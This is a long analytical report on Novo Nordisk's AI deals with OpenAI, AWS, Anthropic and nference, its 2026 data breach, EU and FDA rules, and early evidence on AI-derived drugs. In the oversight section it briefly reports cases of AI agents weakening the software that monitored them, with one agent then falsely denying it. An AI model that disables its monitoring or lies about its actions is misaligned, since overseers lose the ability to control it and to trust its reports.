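On 20 October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose software helps drug companies manage development. Mills (2026) was the first to report the purchase, in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, and presented it as part of a race with Anthropic to sell AI to scientists. Orchestra's agents track studies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the price.

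OpenAI argued that drug companies must coordinate each project across many departments and outside partners, often with computer systems that don't communicate with each other. If a contractor is late making tablets for a trial, for example, the clinics that have begun recruiting and the people preparing the application to the regulator need to know. An agent with access to everyone's schedules could detect the delay and work out which other dates have to change.

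This may be more useful to a company like Novo than a better score in chemistry. O'Dwyer of IQVIA hopes AI will shorten the gaps between trials. Software that did so could speed up drugs Novo is already testing, and Novo could measure the effect within a few years. OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra's software with Rosalind but gave no release date, so Novo can't count on it for the integration Novo promised by the end of 2026.

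### What is known about Novo's own use

In its 3 June announcement, OpenAI described current work as relying on "frontier AI capabilities", a phrase that could refer to any of its advanced models. It used the future tense for GPT-Rosalind, writing that the model "will help teams connect evidence". Novo's Mishal Patel likewise wrote only of exploring the model. He hoped it would support "more rigorous, practical approaches to drug discovery" and did not mention any results.

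Novo therefore had access to GPT-Rosalind from June and intended to try it in research. It is not public how many of its scientists use the model or for which diseases. Novo does not appear to have credited the model with a target, a compound or a trial decision.

Some stock-market articles treat the model as a reason to expect better or faster obesity drugs from Novo. They base this on the partnership and OpenAI's claims about what the model can do, not on anything Novo has reported about its own projects. The inference is weak even if the model works well, because Amgen and Moderna had the model before Novo did.

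## Data protection, security and drug regulation

In April, Novo Nordisk promised "strict data protection, governance and human oversight" for its work with OpenAI, but gave no details. Eight weeks later it disclosed that someone had copied data from its internal systems, including data on trial patients.

Patient records are the most sensitive material Novo could give an AI model. A trial database has a record for each participant, with measurements such as weight and blood sugar from every visit. Averages would be safer to share but much less useful, since they can't show, for example, which patients stopped increasing their dose of CagriSema. Drug companies therefore replace each name with a code (pseudonymisation), and the clinic keeps the list that links codes to names.

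The structures of unpublished compounds are the Novo data that would be most valuable to a competitor. Novo can patent a molecule only if it is new, and in Europe a molecule normally stops counting as new once anyone has made it public. Yet a chemist who wants a model to compare ten variants of an unpublished compound has to send it the structures. Factory records would also interest a competitor, because they show how Novo makes semaglutide in large quantities. Tampering with these records is as serious a risk as theft, since Novo uses them to decide whether a batch is safe to sell.

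### OpenAI's standard terms

Novo's contract with OpenAI is not public. OpenAI's standard business terms are the best guide to it, though a customer of Novo's size can usually negotiate changes.

OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, including what employees type and what the models answer, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same promise without the words "by default", but customers can choose to let OpenAI train on their data. Whether Lilly could benefit from Novo's trial results through a later OpenAI model therefore depends on what Novo has agreed to.

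OpenAI may sometimes look at customers' data even if it doesn't train on it. Under a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI can use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A small group of authorised employees can read conversations for specific reasons, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's policy. According to the same summary, OpenAI normally keeps data for no more than 30 days when customers send it through the API, which lets a company's own software use the models.

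OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers decide how long it stores their data (OpenAI, 2026), and companies that qualify can have it keep no API data. Storing data for less time leaves less for a thief to steal. But OpenAI relies partly on later reviews of stored data to detect misuse of GPT-Rosalind, so Novo may have to let it store some data from its most sensitive research.

Some of OpenAI's data protections are standard, while others depend on the customer's settings. *Data governance and compliance*, OpenAI's guide for administrators, lists encryption among the standard ones. Eligible customers can also choose to store their data in Europe, but they must select European processing separately if they want the models to run there too.

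OpenAI's standard terms also cover who owns a discovery, which Novo's release did not. The customer owns the model's output, and OpenAI gives up any claim to it. If Novo's contract follows these terms, OpenAI would have no share in a drug that its model suggested. But if a chemist at Lilly asked a similar question and got the same molecule, Lilly could own that output too. Owning the output does not guarantee a patent, because the American and European patent offices accept only humans as inventors.

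OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override a customer's own agreement wherever the two conflict. That clause could weaken whatever Novo negotiated, so Novo's lawyers would have good reason to exclude it.

### The 2026 break-in at Novo

On 5 June, Digi.no's *Novo Nordisk gjenoppbygger IT-systemer fra bunnen av* (2026) reported that Novo was rebuilding IT systems from scratch after a security incident. The article came from the Danish engineering newspaper *Ingeniøren*. Novo was still setting up its new development environment, the systems programmers use to write and test software.

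Six days later, Novo Nordisk (2026) confirmed that someone had gained access to a limited number of internal systems and copied non-public data, some of it personal. Novo had taken certain systems offline, brought in outside experts and contacted the authorities, and its core operations were still running. B.T.'s *Hackergruppe påstår at stå bag angreb mod Novo Nordisk* (2026) noted that Novo did not say whether it knew who was responsible or exactly when the incident had happened.

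Most of the other details come from FulcrumSec, the group that says it carried out the attack. FulcrumSec, which appeared in October 2025, steals data and threatens to publish it, whereas ransomware groups lock their victims' computers. Arghire's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack* reports that the group says it gained access in March with an access token for GitHub, a service where companies keep source code. An access token works like a password for software. The group says it used the token to copy Novo's code and found more credentials in it. pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack* adds that the original credentials were dormant, and that the group claims to have found others even after Novo discovered the breach.

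The hacker group FulcrumSec demanded $25 million (S$32 million) from Novo. It told Reuters that it first contacted Novo's executives at the start of June and that Novo replied about two days later from an anonymous email address, according to The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026). The group says Novo refused to pay. Paganini (2026), in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*, dates the first leaks to 15 June. The leak reported in teiss' *FulcrumSec hacker group leaked over 250 GB of data* is about a fifth of the 1.3 terabytes the group claims to have.

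| Data | What FulcrumSec claims to have taken | What Novo has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial patients | Pseudonymised records of about 11,500 people | A limited amount of pseudonymised data from some trials, including sex, year of birth, biomarkers, health and lifestyle |
| Doctors and employees | Information on thousands of people | Copying of a limited amount of data on healthcare professionals, which Novo calls non-sensitive |
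| Drugs | Data on marketed and experimental drugs, including CagriSema, and compound structures | Copying of some non-public data, with no drug named |
| AI | Source code and models, with 30 models and 70 datasets in a second leak | Not confirmed |
| Factories | Data on software that communicates with sensors and machinery | Not confirmed |

The entries on Novo's side of the table come from its announcement, its *Incident update* and a letter to healthcare professionals (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The figures for the second leak are the least certain because they come from Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*, which repeats another outlet's account of the hackers' claims. FulcrumSec said it would not release the data on patients, doctors, employees or factory software.

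Reuters could not verify the files, but Novo confirmed a theft, and Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who follows FulcrumSec, told Reuters that the group's claims usually prove true. The patient figure suggests that the theft was partial, because FulcrumSec names several large semaglutide trials, including SELECT, which alone enrolled more than 17,000 people.

According to pharmaphorum, a second hacker claimed to have broken in and gone after Novo's AI work in an unrelated attack, which Novo had not acknowledged. *Hackere håner Novo* (Andersen and Kildebogaard, 2026) reported that two groups said they had demanded ransoms.

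Novo told patients that no one could use the breach to identify them, because the list linking codes to names was not exposed. This is probably true of most participants, but it is too confident as a claim about all of them. In Scientific American's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk breach exposed patients’ clinical trial data*, the security expert Nathan Wenzler warned that criminals combine new leaks with older ones. If an older leak contained someone's birth year, sex and an unusual diagnosis, those three facts might match only one record in a trial.

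The loss of research data may hurt Novo more. Digi.no's *Novo Nordisk utsatt for dataangrep* (2026) reports that Willkan told *Ingeniøren* that FulcrumSec was probably the worst group that could have hit a company with such expensive research, because it takes the time to work out which files are valuable. If the files published in mid-June included a compound that Novo had not yet tried to patent, Novo would have to apply for a European patent by mid-December 2026 to keep the leak from counting against it. European patent law disregards a disclosure that results from an evident abuse, such as theft, but only if the owner applies within six months.

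### The attack that also hit OpenAI

*Ingeniøren* quoted an expert who noticed that Novo's trouble coincided with a worldwide cyberattack that had also affected OpenAI. On 11 May a group called TeamPCP slipped malicious code into TanStack, a set of free software components that many programmers use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The code infected the computers of programmers who downloaded the altered components.

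Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those affected by the TanStack attack. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers had taken a limited number of credentials from its source code, and that it had found no evidence that they had accessed customers' data. OpenAI had been introducing protections that would have blocked the malicious download, but had not yet installed them on those two devices.

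Neither company's statement connects the two incidents, and OpenAI's does not mention Novo. FulcrumSec's account also suggests they are unrelated, since it dates the break-in to about two months before the TanStack attack and involves a different group. That account is unverified, and Novo has not given its own date, so a link is still possible. But an overlap in time is weak evidence of a link when one of the attacks affected so many organisations.

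If FulcrumSec is telling the truth, the weak point was a forgotten login at Novo, and nothing in OpenAI's terms would have helped. This matters for the partnership because an agent that searches trial data or production records also needs logins. Each system Novo connects to a model adds at least one login that someone has to protect and eventually cancel. The rebuilding may also have delayed the pilots, since Novo was replacing its programmers' systems in the same week that OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to companies outside the United States.

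### EU law on health data

Pseudonymised trial data still counts as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for a company that can realistically link it to people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same data may not be personal for a recipient that can't realistically do so. OpenAI might be such a recipient, but Novo would be unwise to assume this, because a model can also search for other information about a patient, which might identify them.

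The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research with suitable safeguards. A company that has a supplier process the data also needs a contract that allows the supplier to do so only on the company's instructions. OpenAI offers a standard contract, and its Irish subsidiary is the contracting party for customers in the European Economic Area (OpenAI, 2025).

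Novo could use a model to study side effects at different doses in its old trials, if patients' consent or the research exception covers the work. The safest method would be to give the model only a description of how the data is organised, have it write the statistical code, and run that code on Novo's own computers, so that the model never receives a patient's record. Novo could not simply feed the same records into a sales tool to find people likely to buy Wegovy, because patients gave their data for research.

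The GDPR also gives companies 72 hours to report a serious breach to the regulator. According to FulcrumSec, Novo first replied eight days before its public announcement. The deadline applies only to the report to the regulator, and Novo has not published the date of that report, so the eight-day gap does not show that Novo missed the deadline.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems built and put into use solely for scientific research. GPT-Rosalind may qualify because OpenAI restricts it to research, but ChatGPT, which people use for all kinds of work, does not. This difference matters little to Novo's chemists, since the Act's heaviest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses that does not include drug discovery. Novo can therefore use either model to compare possible obesity targets without taking on those duties.

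The EU AI Act restricts how Novo can use AI to manage its staff. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so Novo could not use a model to judge sales representatives' motivation from their voices. Software that ranks job applicants is legal but classed as high-risk, and companies that use it will have duties such as keeping logs and assigning trained people to oversee it.

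An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as an app that recommends insulin doses.

### American and European guidance on AI in drug development

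The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes office work, such as drafting an application, that does not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. Novo can use GPT-Rosalind to suggest compounds without justifying the model to the FDA, because the agency will judge each compound by its test results.

The guidance covers AI that helps produce evidence for a regulator's decision. The company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is reliable enough for that role.

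In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction and wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk. Those participants would go home after a dose, while the others would stay under observation for 24 hours. The FDA rates this use as high-risk because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. Novo could not use a language model for that decision in a trial without extensive testing.

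The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar view in a paper from September 2024. It considers AI in early discovery low-risk, since a mistake there mainly harms the company itself, but it is stricter once the results form part of the evidence for approval. For the large trials that decide whether a drug is approved, it expects companies to fix a model in advance and does not accept one that keeps learning during the trial. This is awkward for OpenAI's customers, because OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind every few months. A three-year Phase 3 programme could outlast several versions, so Novo would need OpenAI to guarantee that the version it started with would remain available.

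Regulators accept AI that meets these conditions. In March 2025 the EMA approved AIM-NASH, a tool that helps a pathologist grade damage in liver biopsies, for use in trials. Its developers froze the model beforehand, and a pathologist remains responsible for each reading. Novo could use it in trials of semaglutide for fatty liver disease. AIM-NASH analyses images for one narrow purpose, which makes it far easier to test than a language model that can answer almost any question.

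### Annex 22 and the factory

The EU's rules for making medicines are stricter about language models. In July 2025, the European Commission published for consultation a draft of Annex 22, which would add a section on AI to those rules. The draft had no legal force, but it gives a good idea of what inspectors are likely to accept.

The draft deals mainly with "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. The manufacturer must also show, using test data not used in training, that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. The draft states that companies should not use language models in critical steps, because their answers vary.

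A language model therefore could not decide whether a batch of Wegovy is fit for sale. EU law already requires a qualified person to certify each batch. A fixed image-recognition model could inspect filled syringes for cracks or particles if Novo had tested it properly.

The draft permits language models outside the critical steps if trained staff take responsibility for the output. Novo could use one to write a training course for filling-line operators, which an experienced operator would then correct. The boundary is harder to draw when an engineer uses a model to search old reports for earlier cases of a fault. This is an ordinary search if the engineer reads the reports and decides the cause. But if the model misses a report and the engineer concludes that the fault is new, the model's mistake has affected a decision about quality.

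Under the draft, "full integration" of language models in Novo's factories could cover planning and paperwork but not decisions about quality.

### What human oversight can catch

People are good at catching errors they can check independently. A statistician can rerun a model's code, and a chemist can test its prediction of a compound's strength. Omissions are harder to notice, because a model's review can leave out an important study and still read well. The reviewer will find the gap only by knowing the study or repeating the search. The AI Act calls the tendency to trust a system too much "automation bias" and requires companies that build high-risk systems to make the people overseeing those systems aware of it.

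Agents are harder to supervise because they can change something before anyone reads their answer. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

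A Novo scientist who read only that agent's final report would have had little reason to suspect anything. Novo can limit the damage an agent can do by giving it a read-only copy of the data it needs and a login that expires when the task ends. Expiring logins would also have made FulcrumSec's break-in harder, if the group did get in with unused credentials.

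## AI deals by Novo's rivals, and Novo's further deals from August 2026

At least three other large drugmakers signed with OpenAI before Novo did. Sanofi and Moderna came first, and Eli Lilly followed in June 2024, according to BioSpace's *Lilly Teams With OpenAI to Tackle Threat of Drug-Resistant Bacteria*. Lilly signed almost two years before Novo, so access to OpenAI's models alone doesn't set Novo apart from Lilly. The deal gives Novo an edge only if it goes further than its rivals' deals, or if Novo combines the models with something its rivals lack.

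### Lilly's agreements

Lilly's work with OpenAI aimed only to invent drugs against bacteria that existing antibiotics no longer kill. In Eli Lilly's *Lilly collaborates with OpenAI to discover novel medicines to treat drug-resistant bacteria* (2024), Diogo Rau, the company's chief information and digital officer, called this resistance a "growing but overlooked threat". The companies did not disclose the payment, the bacteria they would work on first or a schedule. On paper, Novo's deal covers far more, including factories, sales and staff training. Lilly may have widened its use of OpenAI's technology since 2024. Fattorini groups it with Novo, Moderna and Sanofi as companies bringing that technology into both drug discovery and development.

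Lilly also announced in October 2025 that it would build a supercomputer with Nvidia, using just over 1,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. Gefion, the Danish supercomputer that Novo uses, has about 1,500 chips, but they are from an older generation, and Novo shares them with other customers, including a weather service. Lilly runs its machine itself, so it doesn't have to wait for other customers to train its models.

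In 2026, Lilly made two further agreements, one worth $1 billion with Nvidia for a joint research lab and one worth $2.75 billion with Insilico Medicine, which designs drug candidates with AI (Robinson, 2026, *Novo Nordisk and AWS Partner on “AI Co-Innovation Hub”*). Lilly and Nvidia plan to invest up to the $1 billion together over five years in staff, equipment and computing. The Insilico figure is probably mostly milestone payments, which Lilly would owe only if drugs succeed. In Novo's 2025 agreement with Valo Health, the near-term payments were about 4 percent of the possible total. If Lilly's agreement has the same proportions, Insilico can expect about $110 million in the near term.

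Robinson also reports that Lilly signed 16 AI partnerships in 2025, which may be the GlobalData count that Kartal Allen cited. The count shows that Lilly is keen on AI but little else, because it gives a software licence the same weight as a billion-dollar research programme.

None of these agreements explains Lilly's lead in obesity drugs. Lilly launched tirzepatide in 2022, two years before it signed with OpenAI. Its pill, Foundayo, and its next injection, retatrutide, were already in late-stage trials when it made most of its AI deals. AI may still help Lilly develop better obesity drugs, but none of those would be on sale yet.

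### Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and Amgen

Other drugmakers have made commitments at least as large as Novo's with different suppliers. The American company Merck has an agreement with Google Cloud worth up to $1 billion, though a customer that uses less than it planned normally pays less. Google Cloud rents out computing and sells access to Google's Gemini models, so Merck is buying roughly what Novo gets from OpenAI and Amazon together.

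Bristol Myers Squibb, another American drugmaker, agreed in May 2026 to give more than 30,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude, Fattorini reports. The company is also one of six organisations in closer research partnerships with Anthropic's scientists, according to Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

Amgen is the most awkward case for Novo because it competes in obesity and has the same specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. In 2025 it began Phase 3 trials of MariTide, an obesity injection that patients would take once a month or less often. OpenAI named Amgen among the first users of GPT-Rosalind in April, about seven weeks before Novo got the model. That head start hardly matters, since it is only about 1 percent of a 12.5-year development programme, but Novo can't treat GPT-Rosalind as a private advantage.

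The overlap extends to most of Novo's main technology suppliers:

| Supplier to Novo | Other drugmakers it works with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lilly, Sanofi, Moderna, Amgen |
| Anthropic | Bristol Myers Squibb and several smaller companies |
| Nvidia | Lilly |
| Google | Merck |

### Amazon's engineers in London

Novo's next large AI deal after OpenAI was with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Novo Nordisk (2026) announced on 10 August that AWS would be its preferred cloud provider and "strategic AI partner". The two companies have set up a research hub in Novo's existing London offices, where AWS engineers work beside Novo's scientists and use Novo's data.

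Novo wants the hub to shorten the time from choosing a drug target to giving the first person a dose, a more specific goal than any in the OpenAI announcement. The process takes eight or nine years, by The Scientist's figures. Novo could measure progress by publishing how long the process takes for its projects, before and after the hub opened. Even if the hub halved the time, though, a project that started in August 2026 would not reach its first volunteer until about late 2030.

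Novo's scientists will use Amazon Bio Discovery, a service for drug research, and Bedrock, the service through which Novo already uses Claude. They want to find targets, design drugs and connect genetic, imaging and trial data, so that early research can shape later trials. For example, if genetic data suggested that people with a certain variant lose little weight on a drug, Novo could recruit enough people with and without the variant to test this in the trial. Novo will also use AgentCore, Amazon's software for building and running AI agents, in its general operations.

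Novo says its earlier work with AWS has reduced the time it spends on clinical documents and helped more than 25,000 employees become more productive. It did not say how it measured either effect. The documents are probably the trial reports that NovoScribe writes with Claude on Bedrock. If so, Amazon is the third supplier to be credited with the same time saving, after MongoDB and Anthropic.

The agreement also has a commercial side that OpenAI can't match. Novo works with Amazon Pharmacy, Amazon's advertising business and One Medical, Amazon's chain of clinics. These businesses could help Novo reach patients who pay for Wegovy themselves, a group it was slow to serve. This commercial side has little to do with AI. BioPharm International (2026) noted that the companies disclosed neither the financial terms nor when AI-assisted projects might produce a medicine.

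### Claude for research and software

On 16 September Novo announced a collaboration with Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. The two companies will work on drug discovery problems that Novo's scientists and computational teams have identified. Novo says it will first test Claude Science on specific research and development tasks.

Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes it as an app that combines the tools and software packages researchers commonly use and produces results that others can audit. According to R&D World, it adds software and database connections to Anthropic's existing Claude models, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind extra training in biology. It isn't obvious which approach is better, since Scale AI's results suggest that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.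 Novo could best choose between the two products by testing both on the same problems.

According to *Novo & Anthropic* (Potter, 2026), Anthropic published laboratory results in August from a project in which Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and reported that Claude did as well as leading human experts or better. OpenAI published similar results for its general models in November. Neither company has shown that designing such proteins leads to a better medicine.

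Under the other part of the agreement, Novo will use Anthropic's models to write software, which it calls "a key enabler for scaling AI across the company". This may produce results sooner than drug discovery. Before a model can search Novo's production records or trial data, someone has to write the code that connects it to them. That work took months when Novo extended NovoScribe to device instructions. Claude could also write the code that connects OpenAI's models to Novo's data.

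Novo did not disclose what it would pay. In *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, Jensen (2026) described its ambition to be "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company" as part of a "war of superlatives" among drugmakers. That description is fair, since no one has defined a measure of how AI-driven a company is.

Unlike an ordinary software supplier, Anthropic has begun to develop drugs itself. In April it paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up building AI tools for drug development, R&D World reported. By October Anthropic had started programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. These don't compete with anything Novo sells. Still, a drugmaker that shares its hardest research problems with another drug developer has an extra reason to be careful about what the contract lets that developer learn.

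### Hospital records from nference

The agreement that nference (2026) announced on 18 November gives Novo access to data it doesn't have. nference, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, analyses records from a network of American hospitals that includes the Mayo Clinic, Duke Health and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The data includes doctors' notes, laboratory results, scans, tissue images, and genetic and protein data from samples patients agreed to give, according to *Novo Nordisk (NYSE: NVO) And AI Firm nference Launch Joint Venture Framework* (Scott, 2026).

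The platform is "federated", which normally means that each hospital keeps its own records, the software runs the analysis at each site, and only the results leave. This is safer than copying everything into one database, which a thief could copy, as Novo learned in 2026. But researchers who can't see the individual records have more trouble spotting errors in them.

Novo will study these records alongside its own trial data. A trial records a patient's weight, blood sugar and side effects carefully, but it usually ends after a year or two and excludes people who don't meet its criteria. Hospital records are messier, but they can cover decades of a patient's care and include the people trials exclude. For example, Novo could study whether people who lost the same amount of weight on semaglutide had different kidney or heart problems five years later. EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk and nference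 Plan AI Research Into Cardiometabolic Disease* (2026) reports that the partners want to measure patients' overall health as well as their weight, and to design trials that do the same.

This suits Novo, which benefits commercially if doctors and insurers come to care more about outcomes other than weight loss. Like STEER, Novo's earlier study of heart disease in patient records, studies based on nference's data will lack random assignment. Novo could use the results to decide which trial to run next, but they could not replace the trial.

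The partners also plan to start companies together, but they have not given a timetable, named a medicine or study, or said who would fund the companies.

### The four deals compared

| Supplier and date | Work covered | Tools | Timetable | Disclosed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Research, manufacturing, supply chain, sales, offices, staff training | OpenAI's general models and GPT-Rosalind | Pilots, then "full integration" by the end of 2026 | None |
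| AWS, August 2026 | From drug target to first human dose, general operations, cloud computing | Bio Discovery, Bedrock, AgentCore | None published | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected research problems, software development | Claude Science and Claude models | None published | None |
| nference, November 2026 | Disease progression, treatment outcomes, trial design, new companies | nference's AI platform and hospital data | None published | None |

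The OpenAI deal is still the broadest, and the only one with a deadline and a promise to train the workforce. It now overlaps with the AWS and Anthropic agreements in drug discovery. Novo has published no sums for any of the four deals, so outsiders can't tell which supplier it pays the most, which would be the simplest guide to how much it relies on each.

### Why Novo signed with so many suppliers

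Novo may not want to depend on one company, and there is decent evidence that it planned to use several from the start. When it announced the OpenAI deal in April, it said the deal built on existing work with "varied technology partners and research organisations". It was already using Claude for trial reports, as The News International's *Novo Nordisk partners with Anthropic to accelerate AI-powered drug discovery* (2026) also pointed out. Robinson traces the AWS relationship back several years, to early projects in data storage and drug discovery. The Anthropic and AWS deals therefore extended old relationships and did not result from disappointment with OpenAI.

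Novo has good practical reasons to have an alternative to OpenAI. A customer that can move some of its work to Claude can negotiate better. OpenAI also replaces its models every few months and can withdraw access to GPT-Rosalind, and the strongest model may be overtaken within months. By late November OpenAI was listing a newer version of GPT-Rosalind at three times the October price. The increase came after Novo had signed with Anthropic, so it can't have been the motive, but a large buyer would expect that sort of risk.

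However, Novo has not publicly given independence as its reason, and the AWS deal partly works against independence. If Novo stores its data with Amazon, builds its agents with Amazon's software and uses Claude through Bedrock, it will find Amazon harder to leave than any single model.

The less flattering explanation is that OpenAI's tools were not good enough. The best evidence is that the deals overlap. Five months after Novo agreed to use OpenAI's models to find drug candidates, it agreed to test a competitor's product on problems in drug discovery. It also chose Anthropic's models for programming, although OpenAI sells Codex for the same purpose. According to Potter, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that Novo's experts had found challenges that Claude is "particularly capable of addressing". She was promoting her own company's product, but her remark suggests that Novo saw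 some difference between Claude and OpenAI's tools.

The timing weakens this explanation. Novo seems to have got GPT-Rosalind on 3 June and announced the Anthropic deal 15 weeks later, which is little time to test a model on real research, decide it wasn't good enough and negotiate with another company. Novo was also in contact with Anthropic before September. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, Novo's outgoing chief scientific adviser, who led the research behind semaglutide, appeared on stage with Anthropic's chief executive on 30 June, the day Claude Science came out. Her appearance suggests that the companies were on good terms less than four weeks after Novo got OpenAI's model, though not that they were already negotiating. The team behind NovoScribe already used Claude Code, so familiarity could explain Novo's choice of Anthropic for programming.

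Novo has published no comparison of the two companies' models and no results from its OpenAI pilots. It hasn't announced that it is ending or shrinking any work with OpenAI, which would be much stronger evidence of disappointment than a new contract with another company. A policy of using several suppliers fits the known dates better than disappointment with OpenAI does. The nference deal isn't evidence about the quality of OpenAI's tools, because no language model contains the private medical records of the Mayo Clinic's patients.

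### Where an advantage could come from

If Novo and Lilly use the same model to search the same published papers for new obesity targets, they should expect similar lists. If AI took two years off every company's development programmes, patients would get drugs sooner, but Novo would still be behind Lilly. Novo would have to buy the models anyway, because it might fall further behind without them.

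The model can give Novo better answers than it gives Lilly only if Novo supplies something Lilly can't, most obviously its trial archive. A Novo scientist can ask which patients in the CagriSema trials stopped increasing their dose, what side effects they had had by then, and whether a slower schedule might have kept them on the drug. Lilly's scientists can read the published averages but not the individual patients' records. Scott calls Novo's archive "unusually deep", which is surely right for insulin and semaglutide.

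But Lilly has private data too, including the full records of the tirzepatide trials. Novo would need those records, including the ones for the patients who lost the most weight, to understand why its own drugs fall short. Lilly also collects data through TuneLab, which it opened in September 2025. TuneLab lets small biotechnology companies use AI models trained on Lilly's research data, and in return they contribute data that improves the models. Novo's archive therefore gives it an advantage mainly in questions about its own drugs, such as how to dose CagriSema or whom to treat with semaglutide. The archive is much less useful for a new target that neither company has studied.

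The hospital records are easier for a rival to match. They include patients on tirzepatide and semaglutide, and Lilly could seek a similar agreement with nference or another network. But only Novo can compare the records with its own trials, patient group by patient group.

The rest depends on how Novo uses the answers. A model that proposes 50 changes to a molecule helps only if chemists can make and test the best of them, and a warning that a trial is recruiting too slowly helps only if a manager acts on it that week. Novo merged its research and development departments in 2025 to make such decisions faster. Lilly could do the same, but neither company can buy faster decisions from a supplier.

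## Whether AI has shortened drug development so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval on 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) was last updated. Santoro (2026), in the University of Chicago Stigler Center's publication ProMarket, also reports that the field has produced no approved medicine. The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, with an FDA decision due in March 2027.

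This means we can't yet use a finished drug to measure how much time AI saves. Industry averages don't help either. IQVIA's median time for clinical development rose to 10 years in 2025, but a typical drug in that figure entered human trials around 2015, before drugmakers had most of today's AI. The available evidence comes from drugs that are still in trials or failed in them.

### How many AI-derived drugs have reached patients

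A study presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting counted 117 AI-derived drugs from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase 1, but only eight had completed Phase 2. Another tracker counted more than 173 programmes in early 2026.

The counts differ because nobody has settled what makes a drug "AI-discovered". In some programmes AI found the target and designed the molecule, while in others it only helped chemists choose which compounds to test. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI, so the counts depend largely on companies' own claims, and the label helps young companies attract investors.

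In the same study, the median AI company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial. That is shorter than the eight or nine years The Scientist gives for getting from a target to Phase 1, but the two periods start at different points. A new company may begin with a target that others have already studied, or license a drug that is nearly ready for trials.

Funding and good software don't guarantee faster drug development. Alphabet launched Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to find drugs with AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. By late July 2026, the company had not named a drug candidate.

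### Zasocitinib, the closest to approval

The FDA has begun a priority review of zasocitinib, a drug from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported in September. Nearly 3,000 people took part in the Phase 3 programme. Across two of the trials, about 30 percent of patients on zasocitinib ended up with completely clear skin, according to BioSpace.

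Another Phase 3 trial compared Takeda's zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. After 16 weeks, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14 percent on Sotyktu. Both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so most of the difference probably comes from the molecules and their doses. The trial is therefore unusually good evidence that zasocitinib is better designed.

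AI's contribution is less clear. The main tool used to design zasocitinib was a physics simulation, although BioSpace describes the drug as "designed with AI". The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, and Nimbus later sold the drug to Takeda for $4 billion. The companies needed a drug that blocked TYK2 but not the related proteins JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, because blocking those could cause side effects. This was difficult because the sites where a drug would bind to the four proteins are "practically identical", according to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*.

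The team used free energy perturbation, which simulates the atoms of a drug and its target to calculate how much a small change to the drug would strengthen or weaken the binding. Chemists can then make only the most promising variants. Extrapolations, which publishes Schrödinger's account of the work, describes this as the first drug programme to use the method at scale. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning, and that the AI label is disputed.

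The scientists, not the software, also made an important choice about which part of TYK2 to target. They started with the part that does its chemical work and later switched to a part that regulates it, because other researchers had published promising data.

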